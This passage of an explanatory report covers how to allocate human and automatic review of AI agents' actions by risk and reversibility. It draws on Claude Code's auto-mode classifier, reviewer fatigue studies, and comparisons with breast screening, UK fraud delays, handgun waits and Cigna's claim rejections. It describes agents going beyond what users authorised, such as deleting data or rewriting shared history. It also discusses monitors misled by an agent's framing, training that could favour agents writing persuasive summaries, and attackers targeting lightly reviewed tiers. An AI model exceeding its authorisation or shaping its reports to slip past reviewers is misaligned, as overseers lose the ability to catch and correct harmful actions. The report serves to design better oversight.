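The best policy sends 80 actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. Although the excess tires her, she still catches some dangerous actions that would otherwise run automatically without review.

The model's result comes from a simulation and follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan calls it "not an empirical finding about real people". The best escalation shares, 64 to 72 percent, are for a set of deliberately difficult actions, and a queue of mostly routine ones would probably need much less escalation. The model leaves out breaks and counts every missed danger equally, however serious it is.

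Its reviewer is also much better than the testers in Anthropic's study. She catches 20 percent of dangerous actions even when exhausted, while they caught 17 percent early in their sessions. The two results match only in the direction of the change.

If a reviewer becomes less reliable with each review, the order of the queue matters as well as its length. The hospital manager should then examine the scans and the payment before the 28 routine proposals.

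### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Reviewers can recover from tiredness overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing agents also does deeper damage: "oversight degrades the overseer". To review an agent well, a person needs to understand the task, follow what the agent is doing and be ready to question it. But handing the task to an agent takes away the practice that maintains her skills, and approving a stream of mostly sound requests teaches her to decide by habit. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem the irony of automation: the more a system does on its own, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases when she has to step in.

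They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training will favour agents that write such summaries, and careful review will become even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both review software and how employers manage reviewers. Software can prompt reviewers to give their own view first (which also limits anchoring), group related actions into one review, and automatically check anything that doesn't need judgement. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff and watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them, much as Anthropic did. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that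 people may start working to improve their measured results instead of reviewing carefully.

There is good evidence that people approve agents' actions out of habit, but weaker evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill, because much of it comes from other uses of automation and AI, such as writing essays. Anthropic's testers were each observed for one session, and the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* may have lost interest rather than ability. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it in people who oversee agents.

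Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts once the person approves. Another is that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that no interface can make up for hours of continuous reviewing. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that training on human preferences depends on the same weakened judgement.

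### The case for automatic checks

Anthropic has responded to habitual approval by no longer asking people about most actions. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode runs a fast filter, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. An automatic check doesn't get tired, and in the planted-command study it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

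The check's mistakes on real work suggest that people can still help by clarifying what they have agreed to. Anthropic's earlier post reports that the check allowed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history, and could have settled that question in seconds.

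Human reviewers help less when the danger is in code that the command runs, because the prompt doesn't show them that code either. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested six existing systems, including auto mode with a substitute model making the decisions, on tasks of this kind. Depending on the system, 35 to 94 percent of the tasks ended in harm. With their own system, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and then judges its effects, 8 percent did.

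For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. That protects them only if they review more carefully than the testers did. A prompt about the hospital's scans should therefore show the manager how many files the agent would delete and whether other copies exist, and it should appear before she gets used to approving routine requests automatically.

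## Where is checking already allocated by risk, and what were the results?

Hardly anyone has measured what happens when reviewers get more time for an AI agent's riskier actions. Better evidence comes from breast screening, banking and handgun sales, where extra checks and enforced delays have been used for years. An American health insurer is a cautionary example of reviews that are mostly a formality.

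### One radiologist or two

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, but these specialists are in short supply, according to Lund University. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need two readers. The software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

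The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the main result in January 2026. That result was for interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

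| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. If standard reading takes two readings per scan, the AI-supported group averaged 1.12, so only about one scan in eight had a second reader. That group needed roughly 47,000 fewer readings than the standard group, and its screening found about 74 more cancers.

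*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent in both groups. The AI-supported system called back slightly more women for further tests (2.2 percent compared with 2.0 percent).

The interval-cancer result is weaker than the table suggests. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to double reading, allowing for up to 20 percent more interval cancers. The AI-supported group had 12 percent fewer, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The result was therefore within the trial's limit, but it did not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers.

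The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, and about two thirds of it came from the additional cancers found at screening. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per thousand. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but longer follow-up would show this more clearly.

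MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can direct scarce attention without worsening results. It does not show how much of the improvement came from directing attention, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans. Those marks may have helped a single radiologist find cancers that two radiologists without them would have missed. To isolate the effect of the risk score, a trial would have to give all radiologists the same marks and vary only how it assigned second readers.

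The trial also varied the number of radiologists who read each scan, not how long they spent on it. A second radiologist can notice something the first would miss however long she looked, so the result does not show that one reviewer should spend longer on high-risk cases. The hospital manager's closest equivalent would be to ask a colleague to check the list of old patient scans that the agent wants to delete.

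A risk score can also miss cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software used in MASAI correctly classifies most cancers that screening detects but only about half of interval cancers. When the software scores a cancer as low-risk, only one radiologist reads the scan, and the software doesn't mark the cancer for them. The interval-cancer count was the right test of the system because it includes cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed.

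### Suspicious payments in the UK

UK banks can delay a payment when they suspect authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into authorising a transfer. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) reports losses of £459.7 million from more than 230,000 cases in 2023. Ninety-eight percent of this fraud went through Faster Payments, a system that moves money almost instantly.

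Banks normally have until the end of the next business day to complete a payment. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) extended that limit for suspicious payments from 30 October 2024. If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the rule works like this:

1. By the end of Tuesday, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. Otherwise it cannot use the extra time.
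2. Also by the end of Tuesday, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful.
3. It can then hold the payment until the end of Friday at the latest, but only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide whether to proceed.

The rule lets a bank delay a payment when it suspects fraud, regardless of the payment's size or how hard the money would be to recover, although both affect the stakes. A bank can therefore delay a suspicious £50 payment but not a £500,000 one that merely looks unusual. According to the Treasury's memorandum, banks also cannot use the power against whole categories of transactions.

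The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, explains the threshold in the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). Reasonable grounds need an objective factual basis and must amount to more than speculation. An unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further. If the hospital were in Britain, its supplier's new bank account would probably not justify a delay by itself, but a report that someone had hacked the supplier's email might. (The hospital might also have no such protection, because larger organisations can agree with their bank that the rule won't apply to them.)

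An earlier draft of the guidance listed risk factors and types of fraud. Banks and other respondents objected that the list would soon be out of date and might lead firms to delay any payment that matched it. Other respondents wanted to keep the list because they feared delays to legitimate payments. The FCA removed it, which gives banks more room for judgement but makes it harder to predict when they will delay a payment.

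The FCA also says that a bank must release the payment as soon as it establishes that it should, instead of routinely waiting until the fourth day. The bank therefore has to use the time to investigate, not just hold the payment. The Treasury hopes that a conversation with the bank will "break the spell" of the fraudster. If the bank is still suspicious after the delay but has learned nothing new, it has no additional grounds for refusing the payment.

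Banks bear some of the cost of both delaying legitimate payments and letting fraudulent ones through. A bank that delays a payment must cover any resulting interest and charges, even if it was right to be suspicious. Since 7 October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse eligible fraud victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks paying half each. If a bank thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a £10,000 payment is fraudulent, its expected share of the reimbursement is £1,500. A few days' interest might cost it only a few pounds, so it has a strong reason to hold the payment. But if the payment is legitimate and the delay makes the customer miss an investment opportunity, she bears that loss herself, which is a good reason to limit when and how long banks can delay payments.

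### Did the payment delays prevent fraud?

Losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams fell after October 2024, but the figures do not show how much of the fall came from payment delays. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that monthly losses over Faster Payments were about 21 percent lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year. The biggest reductions were at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. Frontier attributes the fall at least partly to mandatory reimbursement, which gave firms a financial reason to improve their fraud controls.

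The delay rule took effect in October 2024, the same month as mandatory reimbursement, which gave banks a reason to use the new power. Even a perfect measurement of fraud before and after that month therefore couldn't separate the two policies' effects. Frontier Economics treats the delay rule as background to the evaluation and does not assess it.

The figures are also least reliable for the scams that the delay was meant to stop. In its memorandum, the Treasury singles out investment and romance scams, in which victims trust the fraudster and may need time to reconsider. These victims often take months to realise they have been defrauded. UK Finance, the banking trade association, objects that Frontier counted scams by payment date and so missed many that victims had not yet reported. Frontier acknowledges this and draws no conclusions about long-running scams. UK Finance also reports that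 romance-scam victims can make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise, so a bank may have several chances to intervene.

Some fraud also seems to have moved to international payments, which the reimbursement rules don't cover. Losses from these scams have increased, and if reimbursement caused all of that increase, it would add £39 million a year to the policies' costs. Unlike tumours, fraudsters adapt to checks, and people who attack AI agents can too. A risk score that works well on past attacks may therefore miss new ones.

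Judging the delay itself would require knowing what happened to the delayed payments. In its consultation, the FCA suggested recording how many went through after a delay, how many were found to be fraudulent during the extra time, and how long the delays lasted. These would be much better measures than total fraud, but a payment that goes through isn't necessarily legitimate, because the victim may have insisted on it.

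### Handgun waiting periods

Some American states make handgun buyers wait several days between starting a purchase and taking the gun home, to give anger or despair time to pass. This wait relies more on time alone than the banks' delay does, because it can work without anyone investigating the buyer.

The best-known study is *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, which Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin published in 2017. They used every change in state waiting-period laws since 1970 to compare trends in gun deaths between states that introduced or dropped a waiting period and those that didn't over the same years. They estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent. They calculated that waiting periods were preventing about 750 gun homicides a year in the 17 jurisdictions that had them.

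States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect violence. The researchers therefore separately analyzed the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a temporary waiting period on some states from 1994. Because Congress chose the timing, the change was less likely to reflect local crime trends. They again found a reduction in gun homicides.

Other research supports the effect on suicide more consistently than the effect on homicide. In 2000, Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook compared 32 states that had to change their procedures under the Brady Act with 18 that already met its requirements. They found no significant difference in homicide rates, but gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. In 2018, Griffin Edwards, Erik Nesson and colleagues estimated that purchase delays reduce gun suicides by 2 to 5 percent, without a significant increase in other suicides,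 and found no significant effect on homicide.

Christoph Koenig and David Schindler studied the surge in demand for guns that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states with purchase delays, and homicide rates there were about 3 percent lower than in states where people could buy a handgun immediately. This is evidence that delays reduce homicides, but by much less than 17 percent.

Researchers disagree partly because these laws are hard to study. Homicide rose and fell sharply in the early 1990s, for reasons that varied between states, so the choice of years and comparison states can change the estimate. The Brady Act also required background checks, and police used the waiting period to carry them out. Luca and his colleagues adjusted for background-check laws, but that is less convincing than studying a law that changed only the wait.

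Waiting can also do harm, for example to a buyer who needs a gun to protect herself from a violent partner. Estimates of total deaths already include some of that harm, because they count people who died while waiting, but they leave out injuries and the inconvenience to other buyers.

These studies are fairly good evidence that a hold can prevent some irreversible harm even if nobody examines the case. But it works by giving the person who wants to act time to change her mind. An AI agent that proposes to delete the hospital's scans today will usually propose it again tomorrow unless it gets new information. A hold could still help if the manager approved the deletion in a hurry, provided that she remembers it that evening, changes her mind and can still cancel.

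### Claim reviews that averaged 1.2 seconds

A review can also be a formality that takes almost no time. In March 2023, ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum into one of America's largest health insurers. Cigna's PxDx software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company would pay for. When they did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it without opening the patient's file.

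Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used this system to reject more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that rejecting 50 claims at once took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine, relatively inexpensive procedures and does not use AI. It also said the reviews happen after treatment and therefore do not deny anyone care.

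The last point is correct, but a patient who has already had a test may have to pay for it. An appeal can reverse the rejection, but according to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal. If 10 percent of the 300,000 rejections were wrong (an invented rate) and patients appealed 5 percent of those, only 1,500 of the 30,000 mistakes would be reconsidered.

A very short review could be reasonable if the software were almost never wrong and the amounts were small, because having a doctor read every file might cost more than it saved. In that case, Cigna could have tested the software on a sample of claims and presented its decisions as automatic. Instead, it had doctors sign the decisions, which implied a medical judgement they could not have made in 1.2 seconds.

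Cigna also had less reason than the UK banks to avoid these mistakes. An insurer keeps the money if it wrongly rejects a claim and the patient doesn't appeal, whereas a bank may have to reimburse part of the loss if it lets a fraudulent payment through.

After the report, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for information about PxDx. In July 2023, patients sued the company in California, alleging that it had rejected claims without the individual review that state law required. In 2024, California passed a law that bars insurers from leaving decisions about medical necessity to AI alone. Doctors at Cigna were already signing the rejections, so requiring a doctor's signature wouldn't have solved the problem there.

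### What is missing when people approve AI agents' actions?

Risk-based checking works best under three conditions, which only breast screening clearly met: someone can measure the risk, a clear rule determines which cases get the extra check, and the people in charge find out about mistakes.

| Case | Measure of risk | Trigger for the check or delay | How mistakes come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
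| Breast screening | AI score for each scan | High score | Follow-up for about two years |
| UK payments | Bank's assessment of each payment | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Victims' claims, often months later |
| Handgun purchases | None for individual buyers | Any purchase the law covers | Statistics on deaths |
| Cigna's claims | Mismatch between diagnosis and procedure | Any mismatch | Appeals, which few patients make |

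AI agents often have a trigger for checking, such as a rule that they must ask before running a command, but it often applies regardless of the stakes. Measures of risk are improving, for example in Claude Code's automatic check. But reversibility is harder to score than it looks, as the conflicting ratings in Waghmare and Sufi's study showed.

Agents usually lack feedback on errors most of all. Doctors eventually diagnosed the cancers that screening had missed, so MASAI could count them. When a person approves an agent's action, usually nobody checks later whether it was a mistake. The harm may appear months afterwards in another department, and a wrongly refused action may leave no trace. Planting known errors, as Anthropic did, can show whether reviewers notice a particular kind of danger, but not how often the agent makes real mistakes or how much harm they do.

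The hospital could start gathering useful feedback by logging every request for an old scan, including those staff can't fulfil because someone approved the scan's deletion. If the hospital keeps a backup for the first year, those requests would reveal mistaken deletions while it can still restore the scans.

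## How could an oversight system set the time for each decision?

A hospital that records which deletions turned out to be mistakes can use that record to decide how carefully to check the next deletion. An oversight system could do the same for every kind of action an agent takes. None of the systems described so far does all of this, but most of the parts needed to build one exist.

### A procedure

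For each action that an agent proposes, the system and the people who run it would go through these steps:

1. Estimate the harm if the action is wrong.
2. Estimate how much of that harm someone could undo, allowing for how long people usually take to notice. What remains is the error cost.
3. Estimate the chance that the action is wrong, from similar past actions or from an automatic check. Multiplied by the error cost, this gives the expected loss from letting the action through.
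4. Estimate how much a reviewer could learn per minute from the material in front of her.
5. Estimate what each minute of delay costs, including the cost to people outside the organisation.
6. Choose one of the five options in the table below.
7. Add up the planned review time. If it exceeds what the reviewers have, shorten the reviews whose last minute prevents the least loss.
8. Check a random sample of every kind of action, including those that pass automatically.
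9. Compare the estimates with what happened, and revise them.

| Option | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Automatic passage | The expected loss is smaller than the cost of looking |
| Quick review | The expected loss is modest and mistakes are easy to see |
| Long review | The expected loss is large and more minutes would reveal more |
| Hold | New information is likely to arrive, and waiting does little harm |
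| Refusal | The expected loss exceeds the benefit, and nobody can learn more in time |

Steps 6 and 7 apply the earlier condition that a review should continue until another second saves no more than it costs.

A simpler system would send reviewers whatever is most likely to be wrong. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared ranking answers this way with a fuller ranking, which multiplies the chance of error by how correctable the error is and how much it matters, then divides by the cost of review. They assembled 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and assumed that reviewers had time for 144. Both rankings filled nearly all the places with wrong answers, but the fuller one chose about 102 that the available evidence could correct, compared with 43 for the simpler one. The fuller ranking left 72 percent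 of all the wrong answers uncorrected, and the simpler one left 88 percent.

No human reviewers took part, and the researchers assigned the values for correctability and importance. The fuller ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because those were often hard to correct. That would be a poor result for an agent's actions, because a reviewer who notices a false bank account can refuse the payment without knowing the right account number. The system should therefore estimate how likely she is to notice the mistake, as step 4 does.

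The separate estimates also help the reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against hiding reversibility and similar factors in an unexplained risk score. The hospital manager can work out what to check from "irreversible, new bank account" but not from "risk 83".

### Two hundred actions in an hour

Suppose the hospital's agents now propose 200 actions a day, and the manager has 60 minutes to review them. Four percent of the actions of each kind are wrong, and each minute of review catches half the errors that remain. These figures and the costs in the table are invented.

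| | 180 reversible actions | 15 costly to undo | 5 irreversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one mistake | $20 | $2,000 | $50,000 | |
| Expected loss without review | $144 | $1,200 | $10,000 | About $11,300 |
| Equal division | 18 seconds each | 18 seconds each | 18 seconds each | 60 minutes |
| Expected loss | $117 | $975 | $8,123 | About $9,200 |
| Tiered plan | 20 seconds for 18 of them | 96 seconds each | 6 minutes each | 60 minutes |
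| Expected loss | $141 | $396 | $156 | About $690 |

The tiered plan gives half of the hour to five actions and reduces the expected loss by more than 90% compared with equal division. The best possible division of the 54 minutes it gives to the 20 serious actions would save less than $2 more.

The manager spends six minutes on the sample of reversible actions. Spending them on the serious actions instead would reduce the expected loss by another $100. The hospital gives up that reduction to find out whether reversible actions are still wrong only 4 percent of the time and still cost only $20 to correct.

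The times should be averages, so if the answer on an irreversible action is clear early, the manager should stop reviewing it and spend the remaining time on another one.

The assumption that each minute catches half of the remaining errors is optimistic, since six minutes would then catch 98 percent of them. If a fifth of all errors leave no trace that the manager can see, the tiered plan's expected loss rises to about $2,800, and three quarters of that comes from the five irreversible actions. Longer reviews would hardly reduce this loss. To reduce it, she would have to call the supplier, hold the action while someone else looks into it, or refuse.

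### An irreversible action in the wrong tier

Suppose one of the 180 actions labeled "reversible" would empty a folder that the software lists as backed up, but the backups stopped months ago. The manager has a one in ten chance of sampling this action, and she would then look at it for 20 seconds. The expected loss from the action is $1,959, compared with $31 if she had given it six minutes, and the wrong label nearly quadruples the expected loss of the whole plan.

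Equal division would protect this action slightly better, with an expected loss of $1,625. But 26 of the 180 actions would have to be mislabelled like this before equal division became the better policy overall.

That comparison assumes the labels are wrong by accident. Someone trying to misuse the agent would aim for the tier that gets the least attention. In that tier, the tiered plan catches a harmful action only 2 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent under equal division.

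The opposite mistake costs much less. If the manager spends six minutes on an action that turns out to be reversible, she has less time for the other serious actions, which adds about $130 to the expected loss. An action therefore belongs in the top tier if it has more than about a 7 percent chance of being irreversible. This rule works only while doubtful cases are rare, because ten of them would use up the whole hour.

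The hospital's 24-hour hold also helps, because it applies to every deletion regardless of its label. If half of all mistaken deletions are discovered within a day, the hold halves the expected loss from the mislabelled deletion.

The random sample can also correct labels if reviewers check whether each action really is reversible, but this is slow. If the same mislabelled action comes up every day, it takes 22 days to reach a 90 percent chance that the sample has included it.

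### The two-stage check in Claude Code

Claude Code's automatic check already divides a model's computation in a similar way. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run without one, because users can review them with version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes through the check.

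The first stage produces only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage rereads the same material, reasons about it step by step and can lift the block. Most actions pass the first stage, so the system uses computation for reasoning only where there is some sign of danger.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
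| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. There were only 52 of these, so the full check's miss rate could plausibly be from 8 to 30 percent.

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It raises the miss rate because it wrongly lifts some blocks and cannot add new ones. By these figures, it releases about 95 percent of the first stage's false alarms and 11 percent of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

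Part of this loss comes from a change of threshold, since only the first stage has instructions to err on the side of blocking. The rest has more to do with misread consent, which is behind most of the misses. A long session often contains something that looks like consent, such as approval of a similar action an hour earlier, and a longer examination is more likely to find it.

Giving the check more material can also make it worse. It normally receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic added those, the check did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's framing.

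Whether the second stage is worth having depends on the stakes. If one in 1,000 of the actions it checks is overeager, then in 100,000 actions the second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms and lets through about ten more overeager actions, or one for every 780 false alarms prevented. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. Even so, avoiding 8,100 interruptions may justify ten more untidy folders, but not ten more deleted databases. A system that took stakes into account could let the second stage release only reversible actions, and escalate flagged irreversible ones to a person.

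Claude Code escalates to the user when an agent's actions are blocked three times in a row or 20 times in one session. But the rule counts all blocks equally, regardless of the stakes, and it doesn't escalate an irreversible action that passes the check.

### Queues and review capacity

Even a low rate of false alarms can take up a great deal of reviewers' time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them takes 56 hours.

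Waiting times also rise steeply as reviewers approach their limit. Suppose that a reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour and that requests arrive at random. By a standard queueing formula, a request takes 12 minutes on average, including the review, if 15 arrive per hour, 30 minutes if 18 arrive, and an hour if 19 arrive. At 20, the queue keeps growing. If an organisation keeps its reviewers busy 95 percent of the time, urgent requests will face about the same long waits as trivial ones unless the reviewers take them out of turn.

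*SARC* (2026) proposes a design for controlling AI agents in which each rule for escalating an action must state how long the action's effects would remain reversible. The queue must be short enough for a person to respond within that time; otherwise, the system refuses the action. This prevents a backlog from letting actions through without review, but refusal is the wrong default when delay itself causes harm.

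In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk tier and period. They recommend that when reviewers reach the limit, the organisation slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Agents would then work at the pace of review, so reviewers would not have to rush.

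The 200-action example shows how much a limit could save. If the agents propose twice as many actions and the manager halves the time she spends on each serious one, the expected loss from those actions rises from about $550 to $3,900. Dividing her hour in the best way would reduce the loss only to $2,800. Adding a second reviewer or postponing half of the actions until the next day would provide a second hour of review and reduce the loss to $1,100. That second hour therefore prevents about $1,700 of losses, or more if the manager tires.

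### Measuring the quality of review

Reid and colleagues also recommend measuring the age of the queue, approvals per hour, how often reviewers escalate or overrule, how long they keep each item open, and how many planted errors they catch.

The time an item stays open is easy to record, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the item. The manager could meet a six-minute minimum for all five irreversible actions by opening them in five windows and answering her email. A very short time can show that an item wasn't reviewed properly, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A minimum also wastes time when she sees at once that an action is wrong, so it should apply only to approvals, if at all. It would be better to ask her for something she could know only by checking, such as the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the new account.

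A system can also produce complete review records when nobody has reviewed anything. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) tested software that pauses agents at checkpoints for human approval. In 150 test runs, a script approved every request, and the software paused, resumed and logged each decision as designed. They note that this tests the software and not human judgement.

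Planted errors measure judgement more directly, and they can also help estimate the number of real errors. Suppose the manager samples 360 reversible actions over 20 days and finds three mistakes. If she catches a fifth of planted errors in reviews of the same length, the sample probably contains about 15 mistakes, or 4 percent. This estimate is very rough unless she has been tested on many planted errors. If she caught five out of 25, for example, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 7 to 41 percent.

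Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the system must prevent any harm when a reviewer approves one. Reviewers may become more alert when they know about the planted errors. That is useful, but their results would then overstate how well they do once the planting stops. Reid and colleagues suggest a second test, in which someone re-examines real past decisions with ample time and the organisation compares the results with what reviewers caught under their normal load.

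A good record is a weak reason to stop checking irreversible actions. The hospital takes 20 days to carry out 100 of them. Even if all 100 turn out well, the error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. At $50,000 per mistake, a 3 percent error rate would mean an expected loss of $1,500 per action.

Organisations can also try to raise the evidence rate. If the manager learned twice as fast, it would have the same effect as giving her a second hour. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight AI models as monitors that pick out an agent's consequential decisions and point to the evidence for each. Arranging the evidence by what the agent had done, with links to the sources, improved most results. But on 100 real coding sessions, the best scores for finding the decision and its evidence were only between 0.52 and 0.61 out of 1. The sessions came from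 cases where a user later objected, so the test provides little evidence about decisions that no user noticed.

A monitor like this could mislead a reviewer who checks only what it flags. If it flagged 60 percent of the mistakes among the manager's 20 serious actions and she checked nothing else, the expected loss from those actions would be at least $4,480, eight times what it was without the monitor. She should therefore spend some of the time the monitor saves on parts of the record it didn't flag.

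### What guidance and law require

Guidance on AI agents now widely recommends matching human review to risk and reversibility. Singapore's government, for example, asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and cases where users have set their own limits. Luo and Leon-Garcia add ambiguous requests, because a quick question about what the user wants can prevent hours of misdirected work.

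The European Union's AI Act applies a similar principle to AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them. When a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

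These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

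Even then, Article 14 will not cover every agent that can do irreversible damage. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by what they do. Recruitment agents are high-risk, but an agent is not high-risk just because it writes code. The law would therefore require human oversight of an agent that ranks job applicants, but often not of a coding agent that can delete a company's database. The paper also reports that in early 2026 the technical standard for human oversight was still a draft, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

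None of these laws and recommendations specifies how long a reviewer must spend on a decision, though the two-person rule comes closest to prescribing an amount of scrutiny. Reviewers could easily meet a legal minimum time without thinking, but "commensurate" is so vague that a company could defend almost any review as sufficient. Regulators could instead require companies to report how many planted errors their reviewers catch in each tier. Someone independent would have to choose the errors, since a company could plant easy ones.

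### Objections

Rough scores for stakes are enough for most of the benefit, even if nobody can score them reliably. Turan treats the correct label for an action as a range of opinions because reviewers disagree about it. If a mistake on an irreversible action cost $500,000 instead of $50,000, the tiered plan would have an expected loss of about $2,100, compared with $1,100 for a plan built on the right figure and $82,000 for equal division. The expensive mistake is to put an irreversible action in the reversible tier, and the hospital can make that less likely by using the higher tier whenever two people disagree.

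Incentives are harder to deal with. Companies that sell or operate agents benefit from low scores, and so do users, because every review slows the agent down. Many Claude Code users had set blanket rules that let the agent run whole classes of commands, and auto mode suspends the rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. An agent should never score its own actions, and whoever would bear the loss should help set the error cost. At the hospital, the radiologists should set the tier for deleting scans. These measures help only if someone also audits the scores, because an operator can still describe an action so that it looks harmless.

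Delay also harms people, often ones the reviewer never meets, such as a patient waiting for a drug that the agent wants to order. The delay cost should include their losses. In the example, review prevents an average loss of $1,969 for an irreversible action and $54 for one that is costly to undo. If a day in the queue costs a patient more than $54, reviewing an action that is costly to undo does more harm than good unless the review happens sooner. When delay is dangerous and the action can be undone, as with cutting off a leaking connection, the agent should act first and the manager should review the action immediately afterwards.

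The most serious objection is that automatic checks may catch mistakes better than people do. If a check caught 89 percent of the mistakes among the 200 actions, as Claude Code's did in Anthropic's study of planted commands, the expected loss would fall to about $1,250 before the manager reviewed anything. The testers in that study caught 5 percent of what the check had missed. At that rate, her hour of review would prevent $65 of losses, which may not cover her wages.

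If she could find the remaining mistakes as easily as the example assumes, the same hour would prevent about $1,170. Whether human review is worth its cost therefore depends on whether the reviewer can get information that is unavailable to the check, for instance by asking a radiologist whether anyone still needs the scans.
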